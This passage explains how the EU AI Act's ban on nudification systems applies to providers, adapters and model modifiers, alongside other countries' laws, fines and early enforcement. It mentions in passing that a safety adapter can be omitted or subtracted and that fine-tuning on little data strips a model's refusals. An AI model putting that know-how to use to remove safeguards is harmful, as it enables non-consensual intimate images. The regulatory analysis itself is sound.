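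The ban applies to companies that supply AI systems ("providers" in the Act) if a system's purpose is to produce such material. It also applies if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's explanatory text gives refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters as examples of safeguards. Under that text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

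This gives a company that supplies an image generator a direct reason to install something like a concept-erasing adapter. It may also affect the form of the safeguard, because providers must account for foreseeable ways to get round it without significant technical modification, and a user can omit a separate adapter file without modifying anything. A merged adapter should be easier to defend, although anyone with the original weights can subtract it. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the European Commission announced draft guidelines on how the ban applies. They are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the interpretation could still change.

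It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who uploads an adapter. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to banned practices, and the new text mentions open-source releases in its discussion of corrective measures. But the ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. It also defines placing a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a free adapter may therefore not be covered, though a company that runs an undressing website plainly is.

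The ban does little to make users install safeguards. It forbids deployers, the Act's term for people who use a system professionally, from using it to make the prohibited material. A deployer who uses an unprotected system for lawful work breaks no rule, even if the provider should have protected it. The ban also doesn't directly bind someone who runs a downloaded model for purely personal use.

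Other laws can apply to that person. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026) explains that England and Wales made it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief in it. South Korea punishes creation with up to seven years in prison and possession or viewing with up to three. A 2024 EU directive also requires member states to criminalise fake sexual material, but only when someone makes it available to the public. These laws punish misuse of a model and don't require anyone to keep a safeguard in it. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on new British offences aimed at the tools.

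The maximum fine under the EU ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher limit, and small and medium-sized ones the lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small company with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000. That could still be more than the cost of adding a safeguard, which would give the company a reason to add one if it expected to be caught.

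NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reports that researchers found nine of the ten leading nudification sites still available on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law, which fits the idea that a ban works best on companies the authorities can easily reach. A check on the first afternoon is too early to show how well the law works.

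The European Commission began by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of such apps. It did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, and named no model host in its announcement. Under that law, a host is generally liable for illegal material only if it knows about the material and fails to act. This gives hosts a reason to respond to complaints but little reason to test every adapter.

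### EU duties on people who modify models

The AI Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Almost everyone who makes adapters falls below that threshold, so the duties don't pass to them.

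Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Full fine-tuning takes roughly as much compute per token as pre-training, so a modifier would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Alpaca's 52,000 examples contain about 5 million tokens if they average 100 tokens each, or about a millionth of that amount. A person can remove nearly all of a model's refusals with less data than Alpaca contains.

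Even a modifier above the threshold might not have to preserve refusals. The duties for ordinary general-purpose models cover technical documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. Only providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce serious dangers.

Someone who turns an AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting it to screen job applicants, takes on the provider's duties for the new system. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Under the amended Act, the original provider must tell the new provider about the system's known limitations and failure modes, which could include a tendency to lose refusals during fine-tuning. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.
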